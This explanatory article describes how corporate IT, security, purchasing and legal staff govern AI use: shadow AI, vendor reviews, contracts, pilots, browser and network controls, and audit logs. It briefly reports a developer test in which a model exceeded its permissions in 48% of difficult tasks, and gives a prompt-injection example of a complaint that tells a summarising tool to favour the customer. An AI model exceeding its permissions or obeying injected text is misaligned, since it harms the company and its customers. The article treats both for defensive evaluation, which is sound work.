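# Corporate IT departments as gatekeepers of AI use

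## What does it mean for an IT department to act as a gatekeeper for AI?

In most large organisations, the information technology (IT) department runs the computers, accounts and networks. Together with security, purchasing and legal staff, it also decides which AI products employees may use, what company data may go into them and what the products may do. This makes it a gatekeeper, meaning a party whose cooperation an activity needs and who can prevent harm by withholding it. An auditor, for example, can hold up a share offering by refusing to sign the accounts. An employee who wants a new AI tool usually needs a licence, a login or an installation, and the company controls all of these on its own equipment, though not on the employee's own phone.

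In the United States, 25.0% of business establishments now use AI, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a Fortune article on Goldman Sachs's reading of Census Bureau data. Older figures are not directly comparable because the Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and since November 2025 has asked about AI "in any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Under the new wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, so the change of question alone does not explain the rise to 25% since then. Of firms with at least 250 employees, 37% reported using AI, compared with fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer.

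Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, which surveys a random sample of employed American adults, found in August 2026 that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which included self-employed and gig workers, found that 45% used it at least monthly. Part of the gap between the business and worker figures arises because the Census Bureau asks only about the past two weeks and counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of the same Census survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 accounted for 32% of employment. Another part of the gap may be AI use that the person answering for the business does not know about.

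### One request, and the people who can refuse it

Suppose the marketing team of an insurance company wants an AI writing tool for emails and product pages. The request is ordinary. American firms most often use AI in sales, marketing and strategy, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, and writing is among the most common uses that employees report, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. The tool could plausibly save time too. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing since they took up AI, according to Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. The team leader has tried a free version, likes it, and asks for twenty licences.

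The marketing department's own budget holder may reject the request, preferring to spend the money on advertising. If the money is available, the chief information officer, who heads IT, may object that the company already pays for a similar product or that the new one will not work with existing systems. The chief information security officer asks whether the vendor can protect what marketers type into the tool, and whether the tool requests access to mailboxes or shared folders that it does not need. Purchasing staff can hold out for better terms or reject a supplier that fails the company's checks. Lawyers and privacy staff ask whether customers' personal data may go to this vendor at all, whether the vendor may train its models on that data, and who pays if the tool copies someone else's text.

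The purchase generally needs approval from all of these people, so one refusal may be enough to stop it. In a smaller company, where one person may hold three of the jobs, the conversation takes an afternoon, but in a bank it may take months.

Companies have not settled who should be in charge of AI governance. The *AI Governance Profession Report* from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found no clear best practice for where AI governance staff should sit. Half of them work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* cites IAPP research in which 67% of companies place the main responsibility with the privacy function. That figure may overstate privacy's role, because an association of privacy professionals is likely to hear most from companies where privacy staff are prominent. BSI (2026), the British standards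 body, sees AI governance moving up to chief executives, boards and risk committees. "IT department" is therefore shorthand for a group whose members vary from firm to firm, though IT staff are usually the ones who create the accounts, change the settings and cut off access, whoever makes the decision.

### What the vendor decides and what the organisation decides

The writing tool's vendor, the company that sells or supplies it, chooses or trains the model, shapes which requests it refuses, and writes the standard terms on what happens to customers' text. The insurance company cannot rebuild the model, but it decides where the tool runs, what data it can access and what it may do. The EU AI Act similarly distinguishes a "provider", roughly the vendor, from a "deployer", an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional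 purposes.

The two sets of decisions address different harms. A vendor can train its model to refuse to write fraudulent health claims, which benefits every customer. But the vendor doesn't know which of the insurer's folders hold medical records, or whether a person reads the marketing emails before they go out. Only the insurer can keep the tool away from those records and require someone to read the emails first.

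For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, a study for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Some operators had turned off functions they considered risky, such as a product's ability to act as an agent, and left the rest available. All the operators blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek outright, following government advice. A company that distrusts the model itself can do little except refuse it or limit what it can access. The company also depends on the vendor for finer control, because it can turn off a feature only if the vendor provides a way to do so.

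The organisation is responsible for purchasing, access controls and usage policy. Purchasing is the review before the company signs a contract, when it can still demand changes or decline. At this stage, the insurer would get the vendor's written promise not to train models on the marketing team's drafts. Access controls are the technical limits on who can use the tool and what it can reach. IT gives the twenty marketers accounts through the company login and does not connect the tool to the claims database. The usage policy contains the written rules for staff, for example that nobody may paste in a customer's name and that a person must check every text before publication.

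The company needs contracts, software controls and written rules because each has limits. A contract binds the vendor but doesn't stop an employee from being careless. Software can block the tool's access to a database, but it can't easily detect whether a marketer read the text before publishing it. A written rule can require employees to read carefully, but they can ignore it.

### From office computers to chatbots

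Employees were finding ways around central IT long before AI. In late 1981, staff at Bank of America began bringing in personal computers. The bank had plenty of large machines, but its data-processing budget had no line for small ones, so individual employees and offices bought their own and claimed them as office supplies. In the summer of 1982, the purchasing department noticed unusually large bills from Computerland shops. The bank responded by creating a budget for small computers and standardising on the IBM PC, rather than confiscating the machines.

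Shadow IT is the usual name for any technology that people use for work without the IT department's approval. It can run on existing machines. For example, an employee can write a macro, a small program inside Excel, that ends up running part of a department's accounts without IT's knowledge. When Thomas Chejfec surveyed 129 French IT managers in 2012, Excel macros were the most common example at 19%, ahead of other software at 17% and cloud services at 16%.

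Phones and cloud subscriptions made it even easier to bypass the IT department. A cloud service needs no installation, only a browser and perhaps a credit card. The New Zealand Government's *Why people use shadow cloud* calls unapproved cloud services "shadow cloud" and notes that working on a personal phone, once a standard example of shadow IT, is now accepted practice. Many companies have a "bring your own device" policy, which lets staff use their own phones if the company keeps some control over the data on them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, says in *Shadow IT* (2023) that devices covered by an effective policy are not shadow IT. It attributes most shadow IT to people trying to get their work done with inadequate tools, and advises organisations not to blame them.

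Organisations that discover shadow systems have often responded with something other than a ban. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study that followed 27 such systems after their discovery. Organisations retired some, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed either by IT or by the business unit that had built them.

Like other web services, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, was free to try and ran in a browser. Unlike most of them, it was useful for almost any office task, but employees had to paste in the material to be worked on, which was often confidential. Canale and Soulis recount that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and the case became a standard warning. Many organisations have since bought business versions instead, and among the Australian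 infrastructure operators the approved tool was most often Microsoft Copilot. Employees have nevertheless continued to use unapproved tools. In Microsoft's own research, 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, a figure that ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* repeats from the NCSC's 2026 briefing on the subject.

The technology that IT departments control is changing again. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an AI agent, a model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, so it might edit the files or send the emails itself. Canale and Soulis point out that such agents often run on the employee's laptop with all of the employee's permissions, where controls designed to monitor web traffic detect much less of their activity.

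### What counts as shadow AI

Canale and Soulis adopt an academic definition of shadow IT as anything that lacks formal approval from IT, while the NCSC describes it as "unknown assets". The two definitions give different results for tools that IT knows about and tolerates without approving. One Australian operator, for example, was leaving public chatbots open until it could supply a corporate one, and planned to block them afterwards. IT knew about those chatbots, so "unknown" describes them poorly, but no one had reviewed them or signed a contract for them. Approval is the better test because tolerating a tool gives the company none of the protections that a review is meant to secure.

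Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without the organisation's approval and oversight, including through personal accounts. The NCSC treats it as a form of shadow IT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Oversight here requires company records and controls that cover the activity, so that someone could investigate it afterwards and stop it. Noticing traffic to a chatbot's website is not enough. Most cases are easy to classify under this definition, but three are not.

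A marketer who uses a chatbot through a personal account is using shadow AI even if the company has bought the business version of the same chatbot and the marketer sincerely believes that the use is approved. The company approved only the version that it has under contract and whose accounts it administers. The NCSC warned, in the briefing that ITPro reported, that consumer services may store what users type or use it to improve the product unless the user sets specific privacy controls. *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026) reports that around 34% of respondents to one survey used free versions of company-approved tools. According to Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*, the research firm Sapio polled 2,000 people in the UK and US in November 2025 for BlackFog, a cybersecurity firm with a commercial interest in the problem. A survey that asks only about "unapproved tools"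 could easily miss people who use free versions of approved ones.

An AI feature that a vendor switches on inside software the company approved years ago is harder to classify. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* mentions generative AI built into Microsoft and Adobe products, but its term for unsanctioned use, "bring your own AI", covers only publicly available tools that employees adopt without vetting, so it excludes features that vendors add. One of the Australian interviewees complained that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on", and another said that this put security teams at a disadvantage. If the original approval did not extend to the new feature, and nobody has checked where it sends data or whether the company's logs record it, the feature meets the definition of shadow AI. No employee has broken a rule, so discipline is pointless and IT has to track what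 its vendors change.

Finally, the marketing team gets its writing tool, and a manager starts using it to rank job applicants, through a company account and under a current contract. Whether this use is unapproved depends on what the company approved. If it cleared the product for general office work, the manager may have broken no rule, however unwise the idea. If it cleared the product only for drafting marketing copy, the ranking is unapproved. Even then, it is a doubtful example of shadow AI, because the company still administers the account and can examine any records it keeps. "Breach of the usage policy" describes it better. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues are less strict, and discuss unassessed uses of approved technology as part of the shadow AI problem. They have a point about the risk, since a review that considered only advertising copy will have missed the risks of using the tool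 in hiring.

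## How does a company decide whether to buy or allow an AI product?

In a purchasing review, a company approves a product for a specific use, set of data and contract terms. A full review starts with a request form, an entry in the AI inventory and a risk tier. Staff then question the vendor, check security and privacy, negotiate a contract and run a pilot. If someone with authority approves the tool, the company reviews it again when the contract is up for renewal. Small companies often merge or skip steps.

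Suppose the insurance company's complaints team wants a tool to summarise customer complaints. About 400 arrive each week as emails and call transcripts, and many contain names, policy numbers and details of illnesses. An employee would read each summary and write the reply.

### The request and the risk tier

The request form covers what the tool will do, what data it will receive, which systems it will connect to and who will act on its output. The team leader can attach sample complaints and a list of the mailboxes involved, and IT can check both. But the form also includes a promise that staff will go back to the original complaint whenever a summary leaves something unclear. No reviewer can check that in advance, and the tool saves time only if staff usually don't read the original.

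IT uses the form to add the product to the AI inventory, which lists the AI systems the organisation uses and the owner, purpose and data for each. A good entry also names the underlying model, because many vendors build their products on another company's model. If that model has a fault, the insurer can find every tool that depends on it. The inventory covers only what people report, so IT can't tell from it whether the complaints team already pastes complaints into a free chatbot.

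A request's risk tier determines how much review it gets. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a highly regulated organisation that used three tiers. High-risk projects went to a full committee, middle-tier projects could go ahead on self-service platforms with controls already in place, and teams with low-risk projects could proceed on their own with approved tools. Staff sorted requests by reading short forms instead of holding meetings, which spares simple requests the months-long waits that the researchers found at another firm.

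The insurer might put the summariser in its middle tier. The data is sensitive, but an employee makes every decision and can correct a bad summary. If the tool also decides refunds, the request moves to the top tier, because a mistake costs a customer money before any employee sees it. The committee would then ask how large a refund the tool can grant or refuse, whether it treats groups of customers differently, how a customer can appeal, and who can reverse a payment. The tool would also need access to the payment system, and the law may impose further duties.

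A tool that recommends a refund and waits for an employee to click "approve" falls between these two versions. If employees accept nearly every recommendation, the tool is in practice making the decision and belongs in the top tier, even though an employee formally approves each refund. The reviewer can't tell from the form whether this is happening, and the team leader has a reason to understate the tool's role, since a lower tier means less work. The organisation with three tiers partly addressed this by periodically revisiting projects to see whether their risk had changed.

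### The vendor's answers

The vendor questionnaire covers which model the product uses, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and who can read customers' data. Its weakness is that the seller fills it out. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how much sellers reveal. They scored 39 questionnaires that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, and interviewed nine vendors and ten public employees.

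The form has 23 open questions. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, but only 16 of the 39 earned the top score on that. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a performance measure but gave no number for it. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

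Some of these vendors were reluctant to answer and others were unable to. Several feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. A private insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement, so it may get fuller answers than a city does. Confidentiality doesn't help when the vendor rents its model from a developer that keeps the training data secret, because the vendor doesn't know the answer.

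Kuehnert and colleagues recommend following up the questionnaire with further discussion, independent audits and trials. The insurer could ask the vendor that reported 90% accuracy how many complaints it tested, who marked the summaries, and whether the errors in the other 10% were spelling mistakes or invented injuries. It can also write important answers into the contract, so that a false answer is a breach. This gives the vendor a reason to answer carefully, but it may also make the answers vaguer.

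### Audit reports and certificates

In the security review, staff ask how the vendor encrypts complaints, keeps one customer's data apart from another's, and limits its own employees' access. They should also ask about prompt injection, where someone places text in material an AI reads and the AI follows it as an instruction. Strangers write the complaints, and one could include a line telling the tool to describe the case as urgent and the customer as clearly in the right. Privacy staff ask whether the tool needs the medical details, or whether the insurer can remove names first.

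The usual evidence of a vendor's security is a SOC 2 report, for which an independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often between three months and a year, so it is more useful. The insurer's reviewer should read any exceptions the auditor found and check which products the auditor examined, because the report may cover the vendor's older software but not the new AI tool.

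ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a vendor must show an auditor that it has policies, staff responsible for AI, risk assessments and a process for correcting problems. Certification is some evidence that the vendor will notice and deal with faults. But it covers the management system and doesn't involve measuring the product, so a certified vendor could still sell a tool that leaves out half of what customers complain about.

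Public agencies in the GovAI study often used SOC 2 and ISO certificates as rough signals of good practice. Nothing comparable existed for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job. Researchers are working on ways to assess these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers with graded levels of assurance, and discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay the auditor, as happens with SOC 2. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents an early prototype for assessing individual systems.

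### Developers' safety results

When large AI developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing its training, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, its capacity to improve AI systems, and the safeguards against misuse. It also includes a change log. Much of this has little bearing on whether a company should buy a tool that summarises complaints.

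Some of the developer's test results would matter for the version that pays refunds. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An insurer about to connect a model to its payment system would want to know which of the two the vendor uses.

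OpenAI designed and ran that test itself, and developers' figures can change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the same announcement. The hallucination rate, OpenAI's measure of how often the model makes things up, was listed as 4.2% when the page first appeared on September 3, 2% within about three hours, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

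### Independent tests, and whether buyers use them

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a more transparent measure. The firm gives models factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and non-answers. All the questions are answerable, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge.

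Rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

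The rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrongly among those it did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 4% of the remaining 52%, or about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones per 100, which is more correct answers than Argon but also about eight times as many wrong ones. A researcher who checks every claim may prefer Opus, while an insurer whose staff will rarely check may prefer Argon, which leaves more questions blank.

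The definition also matters when a buyer compares sources. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis reported 50% for the same model. The two tests differ, and OpenAI published too little about its own for an outsider to explain the gap. Both tests showed that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of this directly measures summarising, where the facts are in the complaint and the model doesn't have to remember them, but some tests come closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the Hughes leaderboard, which measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. Artificial Analysis runs a legal test that gives no credit for work containing a serious fabrication, and a banking test in which an AI agent must search company documents and take several steps to resolve a customer's problem. The banking test is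 a reasonable starting point for the refund tool. Reviewers have less evidence on fairness, because Stanford HAI found that the standardised data needed to track it over time does not exist.

A buyer can find safety-relevant facts for free, and the trade press reports them, but there is little evidence that buyers act on them. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon's hallucination rate was higher than Argon's. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article for French IT professionals, presented independent results alongside OpenAI's claims and weighed the fall in hallucinations against an 83% price rise. A buyer who reads such an article may still not reject the vendor. In the GovAI interviews, one city's AI manager was always thinking about training data and its risks to women and people of color, while a finance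 specialist in another city wanted to know only how a product would solve the problem.

Even a buyer who wants to use the results may not be able to. At launch, Google gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The insurer is buying a complaints tool, and the vendor may not let it choose the model or even disclose which one the tool uses.

### The contract

For some buyers, the contract may matter more than the tests. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that terms on how long a vendor keeps data can matter more than benchmark scores. Lawyers start from the vendor's standard terms, its data-processing agreement and its list of subcontractors. After some negotiation, the insurer might sign terms like these for the summariser:

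| Term | What the vendor agrees to | What the insurer still can't check or control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It will not train any model on complaints or summaries. | Training happens on other companies' machines, so the insurer relies on audits and promises. |
| Retention | It deletes complaints after 30 days. | The insurer can't see whether copies remain in backups or logs. |
| Location | It stores and processes the data in the insurer's own country. | Support staff abroad may still be able to open it. |
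| Subcontractors | It lists them, including the model's developer, and gives 30 days' notice of a new one. | The insurer may have no remedy except to leave. |
| Model changes | It gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model. | Smaller adjustments may happen without notice. |
| Incidents | It reports a data breach within 48 hours of discovering it. | The vendor may take months to discover the breach. |
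| Liability | It pays for data breaches up to three times the annual fee, and nothing for inaccurate summaries. | The insurer's losses may be far larger. |
| Vendor failure | It returns the data in a usable format, deletes its own copies and does not sell them. | A bankrupt vendor may have no staff left to do this, and a court may have a say in what happens to its assets. |

For the refund version, the insurer would negotiate harder over liability, because wrong decisions would now be the main danger. It would also want a record of the reasons for each decision, and the right to switch off automatic payments without ending the contract.

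A large insurer can negotiate like this, but a firm with fifteen employees usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the product. It can still compare several vendors' terms, buy the business version rather than the consumer one, and keep its most sensitive data out of the tool. Small buyers can also act together. More than 600 public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, and vendors that want to join or sell to its members generally have to complete its questionnaire. The members can apply more pressure together than one town could alone, although the poor answers show that vendors can complete the form without giving useful information.

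Even good terms offer limited protection. In the opinion article *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) argues that a contract may bring compensation after the damage, but only other options protect the buyer while it is happening. Sweeney's example is from 2011, when a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server on which many companies ran their most important systems. The customers had contracts but no alternative. For the complaints team, an alternative could be as simple as keeping enough trained staff to handle complaints without summaries for a few weeks.

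### The pilot and the approval

A pilot is a limited trial that tests the product on the company's own work, which certificates and benchmarks do not do. Sweeney wants buyers to have proof before they sign. A short trial agreement or a right to cancel after the pilot makes this possible.

The insurer could take 200 closed complaints and remove the names. Experienced staff would list the facts that each summary must contain, then count separately what the tool leaves out and what it invents. The sample should include awkward cases, such as a letter with two unrelated complaints, a sarcastic customer, or an email with a hidden instruction to the tool. For the refund version, the tool would make decisions without paying anyone, while employees decide the same cases independently. The reviewers could then look for patterns in the disagreements, such as fewer refunds for customers who write poor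 English.

A pilot of this size can miss rare errors. If staff find no serious mistake in 200 summaries, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. (With no errors in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3/*n*.) At 400 complaints a week, that would mean six seriously wrong summaries. Staff also tend to be more careful during a trial than a year later.

If the results are good enough, IT and the head of complaints approve the summariser. The committee would decide on the refund tool. The approval should record the permitted use, the permitted data, the model, any conditions and the date of the next review.

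### Changes after approval

The model in the approved product may change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, the rate had risen to 59% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test about software code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Leaving out key facts would also be one of the worst faults in a complaints summariser, although a result on code may not carry over to complaints.

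A buyer can ask the vendor to keep providing the approved version. This makes behaviour more predictable, but it can also leave the buyer with a worse model. An insurer that had insisted on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have missed a large improvement. Developers also eventually retire old versions. It is usually better to keep the 200 test complaints and rerun them whenever the vendor announces a change, which takes little work because staff have already listed the correct facts. If the vendor doesn't announce changes, the insurer can rerun the test every month.

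AI features that vendors add to existing software are harder to catch, because no one buys anything, so no one fills in a request form. One of the Australian interviewees told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff would try such a feature to "see what it does for two days". The insurer's complaints database, bought years ago, might get its own "summarise" button in a routine update. The feature could send the same medical details to a different model under terms that nobody at the insurer has read.

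The purchasing team can ask for a contract clause that keeps new AI features off by default, and IT can require a new request before turning one on. Vendors that want customers to try their features have little reason to agree, especially if the customer is too small to insist. Without the clause, someone has to read the vendor's update notices. A company with hundreds of software products can't study all of them closely, so it makes sense to start with those that hold the most sensitive data.

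Renewal is the last regular check. The reviewer asks whether people use the tool, whether it saves time, what has gone wrong, and whether the model, the subcontractors or the price have changed. The reviewer can answer much of this from usage records, incident reports and a fresh run of the test complaints, but these can't reveal errors that nobody noticed. The insurer may also have less bargaining power by then, because staff have come to depend on the tool. Sweeney warns that introductory prices can look generous for three years before the cost of renewal comes as a surprise. The reviewer should also ask the complaints team how it uses the summaries now. If employees have started to settle refunds from the summary alone, the insurer needs to review the tool again in the top tier.

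## How do access controls and monitoring work on AI tools?

A company has several chances to record an employee's prompt, stop it or limit what it contains. Suppose someone in the insurer's marketing team exports a list of 2,000 customers, with names, addresses and policy numbers, and pastes it into a chatbot to sort them into groups for a renewal campaign. The usage policy forbids this, but the marketer has forgotten or is in a hurry. Whether anything stops the list depends on the laptop, the network, the account and the permissions on the customer database.

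### On the laptop

Device management software, such as Microsoft Intune, lets IT configure company laptops remotely. IT can use it to list the programs on a laptop, remove one, or require staff to use a particular browser. The software doesn't normally record what people type, and Canale and Soulis point out that a software inventory doesn't even show whether anyone uses the programs on it, so IT can't learn anything about the customer list this way. IT also uses device management to install the settings and certificates that several other controls need.

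The browser is the first place where software can check the prompt itself. Edge for Business, the work version of Microsoft's browser, has built-in data loss prevention (DLP), which inspects content leaving the company. When the marketer pastes the list into the consumer version of ChatGPT, Edge compares the text with the company's rules, allows or blocks it, and logs the attempt. Turning on blocking also stops staff from opening the site in browsers that lack the check.

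Microsoft's list of supported outside AI services has 21 entries. A company's rules apply only to the services its IT department selects, and enforcement can be unreliable with a few of them. On an employee's own computer, Edge applies those rules only in the work profile and only to apps connected to the company login.

### Across the network

Browsers encrypt web traffic so that nobody between the laptop and the chatbot can read it. Many companies send outgoing traffic through a secure web gateway, a server that can block particular sites. If the gateway doesn't decrypt the traffic, IT can usually still learn which site the laptop contacted, when, and how much data it sent. IT can use this information to block a chatbot, but not to tell whether an employee sent it a customer list. Canale and Soulis say that a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the site's name, although address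 lookups may still reveal it.

The gateway has to decrypt a prompt to read it, so IT installs a company certificate on the laptop that makes the laptop trust the gateway. The gateway then checks the traffic, encrypts it again and sends it on. This works only on devices the company manages. Decryption also exposes whatever else the employee does online, such as private banking, unless IT exempts those sites.

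A cloud access security broker (CASB), often part of the same product as the gateway, identifies cloud services and applies rules to them. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes gateways as restricting particular AI sites, while a CASB can also stop a file labelled confidential from going to an outside AI tool. A CASB uses a catalogue to recognise services. Microsoft's lists more than 31,000 apps, scored on over 90 risk factors, and by default its CASB can't discover an app that isn't listed. An administrator can add a missing app by hand, but has to know about it first.

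Telling a personal account from a company account is harder, because both use the same website. Some vendors therefore let the gateway add a line to each request listing the company's accounts, as described in OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* and Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*. If the marketer tries a personal account, the vendor checks it against the list and refuses access. Anthropic returns a message telling the user to contact IT, while OpenAI usually just hides the personal workspace.

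Both versions require the gateway to decrypt traffic, and neither works on networks the company doesn't control. OpenAI's instructions have separate steps for phone apps, desktop apps and logged-out use, so a company that stops after the first step covers only part of the product.

### At the login and inside the business plan

If the marketer uses the approved account, they log in through single sign-on, which is one company login for all approved services. IT can use it to restrict the tool to the twenty marketers, record each login and end a person's access on the day they leave. Single sign-on doesn't inspect prompts or affect personal accounts.

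With some products, the login also determines whether someone gets the business or consumer version. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology's help page *Copilot* warns users that without a university login they get the personal version, where the university forbids internal data.

Administrators of a business plan can also turn features on and off, which is one way to handle vendors adding features to software the organisation has already approved. When Microsoft expanded what Copilot Chat could do in Outlook, NTNU needed time to assess the change, so from March 19, 2026, it made the tool unavailable to employees in Outlook, in the mobile app and on the web, but left it available in Teams.

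Some plans allow the company to check prompts on the vendor's side. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes how this works for Claude Enterprise:

1. The marketer submits the prompt, and Anthropic sends the text of the conversation to a server that the insurer or its security supplier runs.
2. That server has five seconds by default to answer "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "deny", the prompt never reaches the model. The marketer sees the reason, along with a standing message from the administrators, for example on how to request an exception.

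This check covers every Claude product in the organisation's plan, on any device, and IT doesn't have to install anything. But it runs on Anthropic's servers, after the list has left the laptop. In the ordinary Claude app, the blocked message also stays in the conversation, under the product's normal retention rules. Anthropic therefore receives the list even though the model doesn't, so the contract's retention terms matter even for prompts that the company blocks. Because each new message resends the whole conversation, the check may also keep blocking messages until the marketer edits the original one or starts a new chat.

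The insurer must also decide whether to block all prompts or let them through unchecked if its own server breaks down. Blocking them protects the data but stops everyone from using the AI tool until the server recovers.

Some large companies build their own gateway to AI vendors instead. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's, which serves more than 12,000 developers and connects to over 100 models from several vendors. Users and applications identify themselves to the gateway, which checks their current place in the organisation and what they may use. The gateway then contacts the vendor with its own credentials, so users and applications never hold a vendor's password or key. If the access check or the data check fails, the gateway rejects the request, but if only the usage tracking fails, traffic continues.

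For uses that require it, PayPal's gateway can replace customers' names with placeholders before a prompt goes to the vendor, and the company can later restore the names. Anthropic's hook can't do this, because it can only allow or deny. In a benchmark, the core of PayPal's gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds. But a company needs engineers to build and run such a gateway, and the gateway controls only the traffic that reaches it.

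### The records afterwards

If nothing blocks the list from being sent, the insurer may want to find out what happened. It usually can if the account was approved, but vendors keep different records.

Microsoft's audit record for each Copilot interaction lists the user, the time, the program, and the files or emails that Copilot opened to produce its answer, along with any sensitivity labels on them. It also shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in one of those files. The record identifies each message by number, and administrators use a separate tool to read the prompts and responses. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default.

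Anthropic offers an exportable log of events from the past 180 days, such as logins and file uploads, with the internet address and device where available. The log omits the titles and content of chats. A company's software can retrieve those, along with files and transcripts of work sessions, through Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar service for ChatGPT Enterprise, in which only a workspace owner can grant access to the text of conversations. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, so a company that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. If the insurer hasn't saved copies and learns of a leak two months after it happened, the relevant logs will be gone.

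### Four ways to send the same list

The table compares the approved account with three alternatives. In this comparison, the personal phone uses a personal account and a mobile network, and the local model runs on the work laptop without contacting any outside service.

| Layer | Approved account, work laptop | Personal account, work laptop | Personal phone | Model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
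| Device management | Sets up the laptop and its certificates | Can also require a protected browser | Nothing, unless the company manages the phone | Can list or remove installed programs |
| Browser controls | Can block pasting | Can block text sent to selected AI sites | Nothing | Little or nothing |
| Web gateway | Identifies the site, and reads the prompt if it decrypts traffic | The same, and can ask the vendor to refuse the account | Nothing | Nothing |
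| CASB | Applies the rules for that service | Identifies the service if it is in the catalogue | Nothing | Nothing |
| DLP | Checks the text in the browser, at the gateway or through the vendor | Checks it in the browser or at the gateway | Nothing | Little, unless it runs on the laptop itself |
| Single sign-on | Grants, logs and withdraws access | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Permissions on the data | Limit what the user and the assistant can open | Limit what the user can copy | Limit what the user can get onto the phone | Limit which files the user can give the model |
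| Business plan settings and logs | Can restrict features, check prompts and keep records | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A personal phone and a local model both bypass most of these controls, but the risks differ. Using the phone sends the customer list to a company that has no contract with the insurer. A local model keeps the list on the laptop, so the main concerns are bad output and having no record of how the employee used the data.

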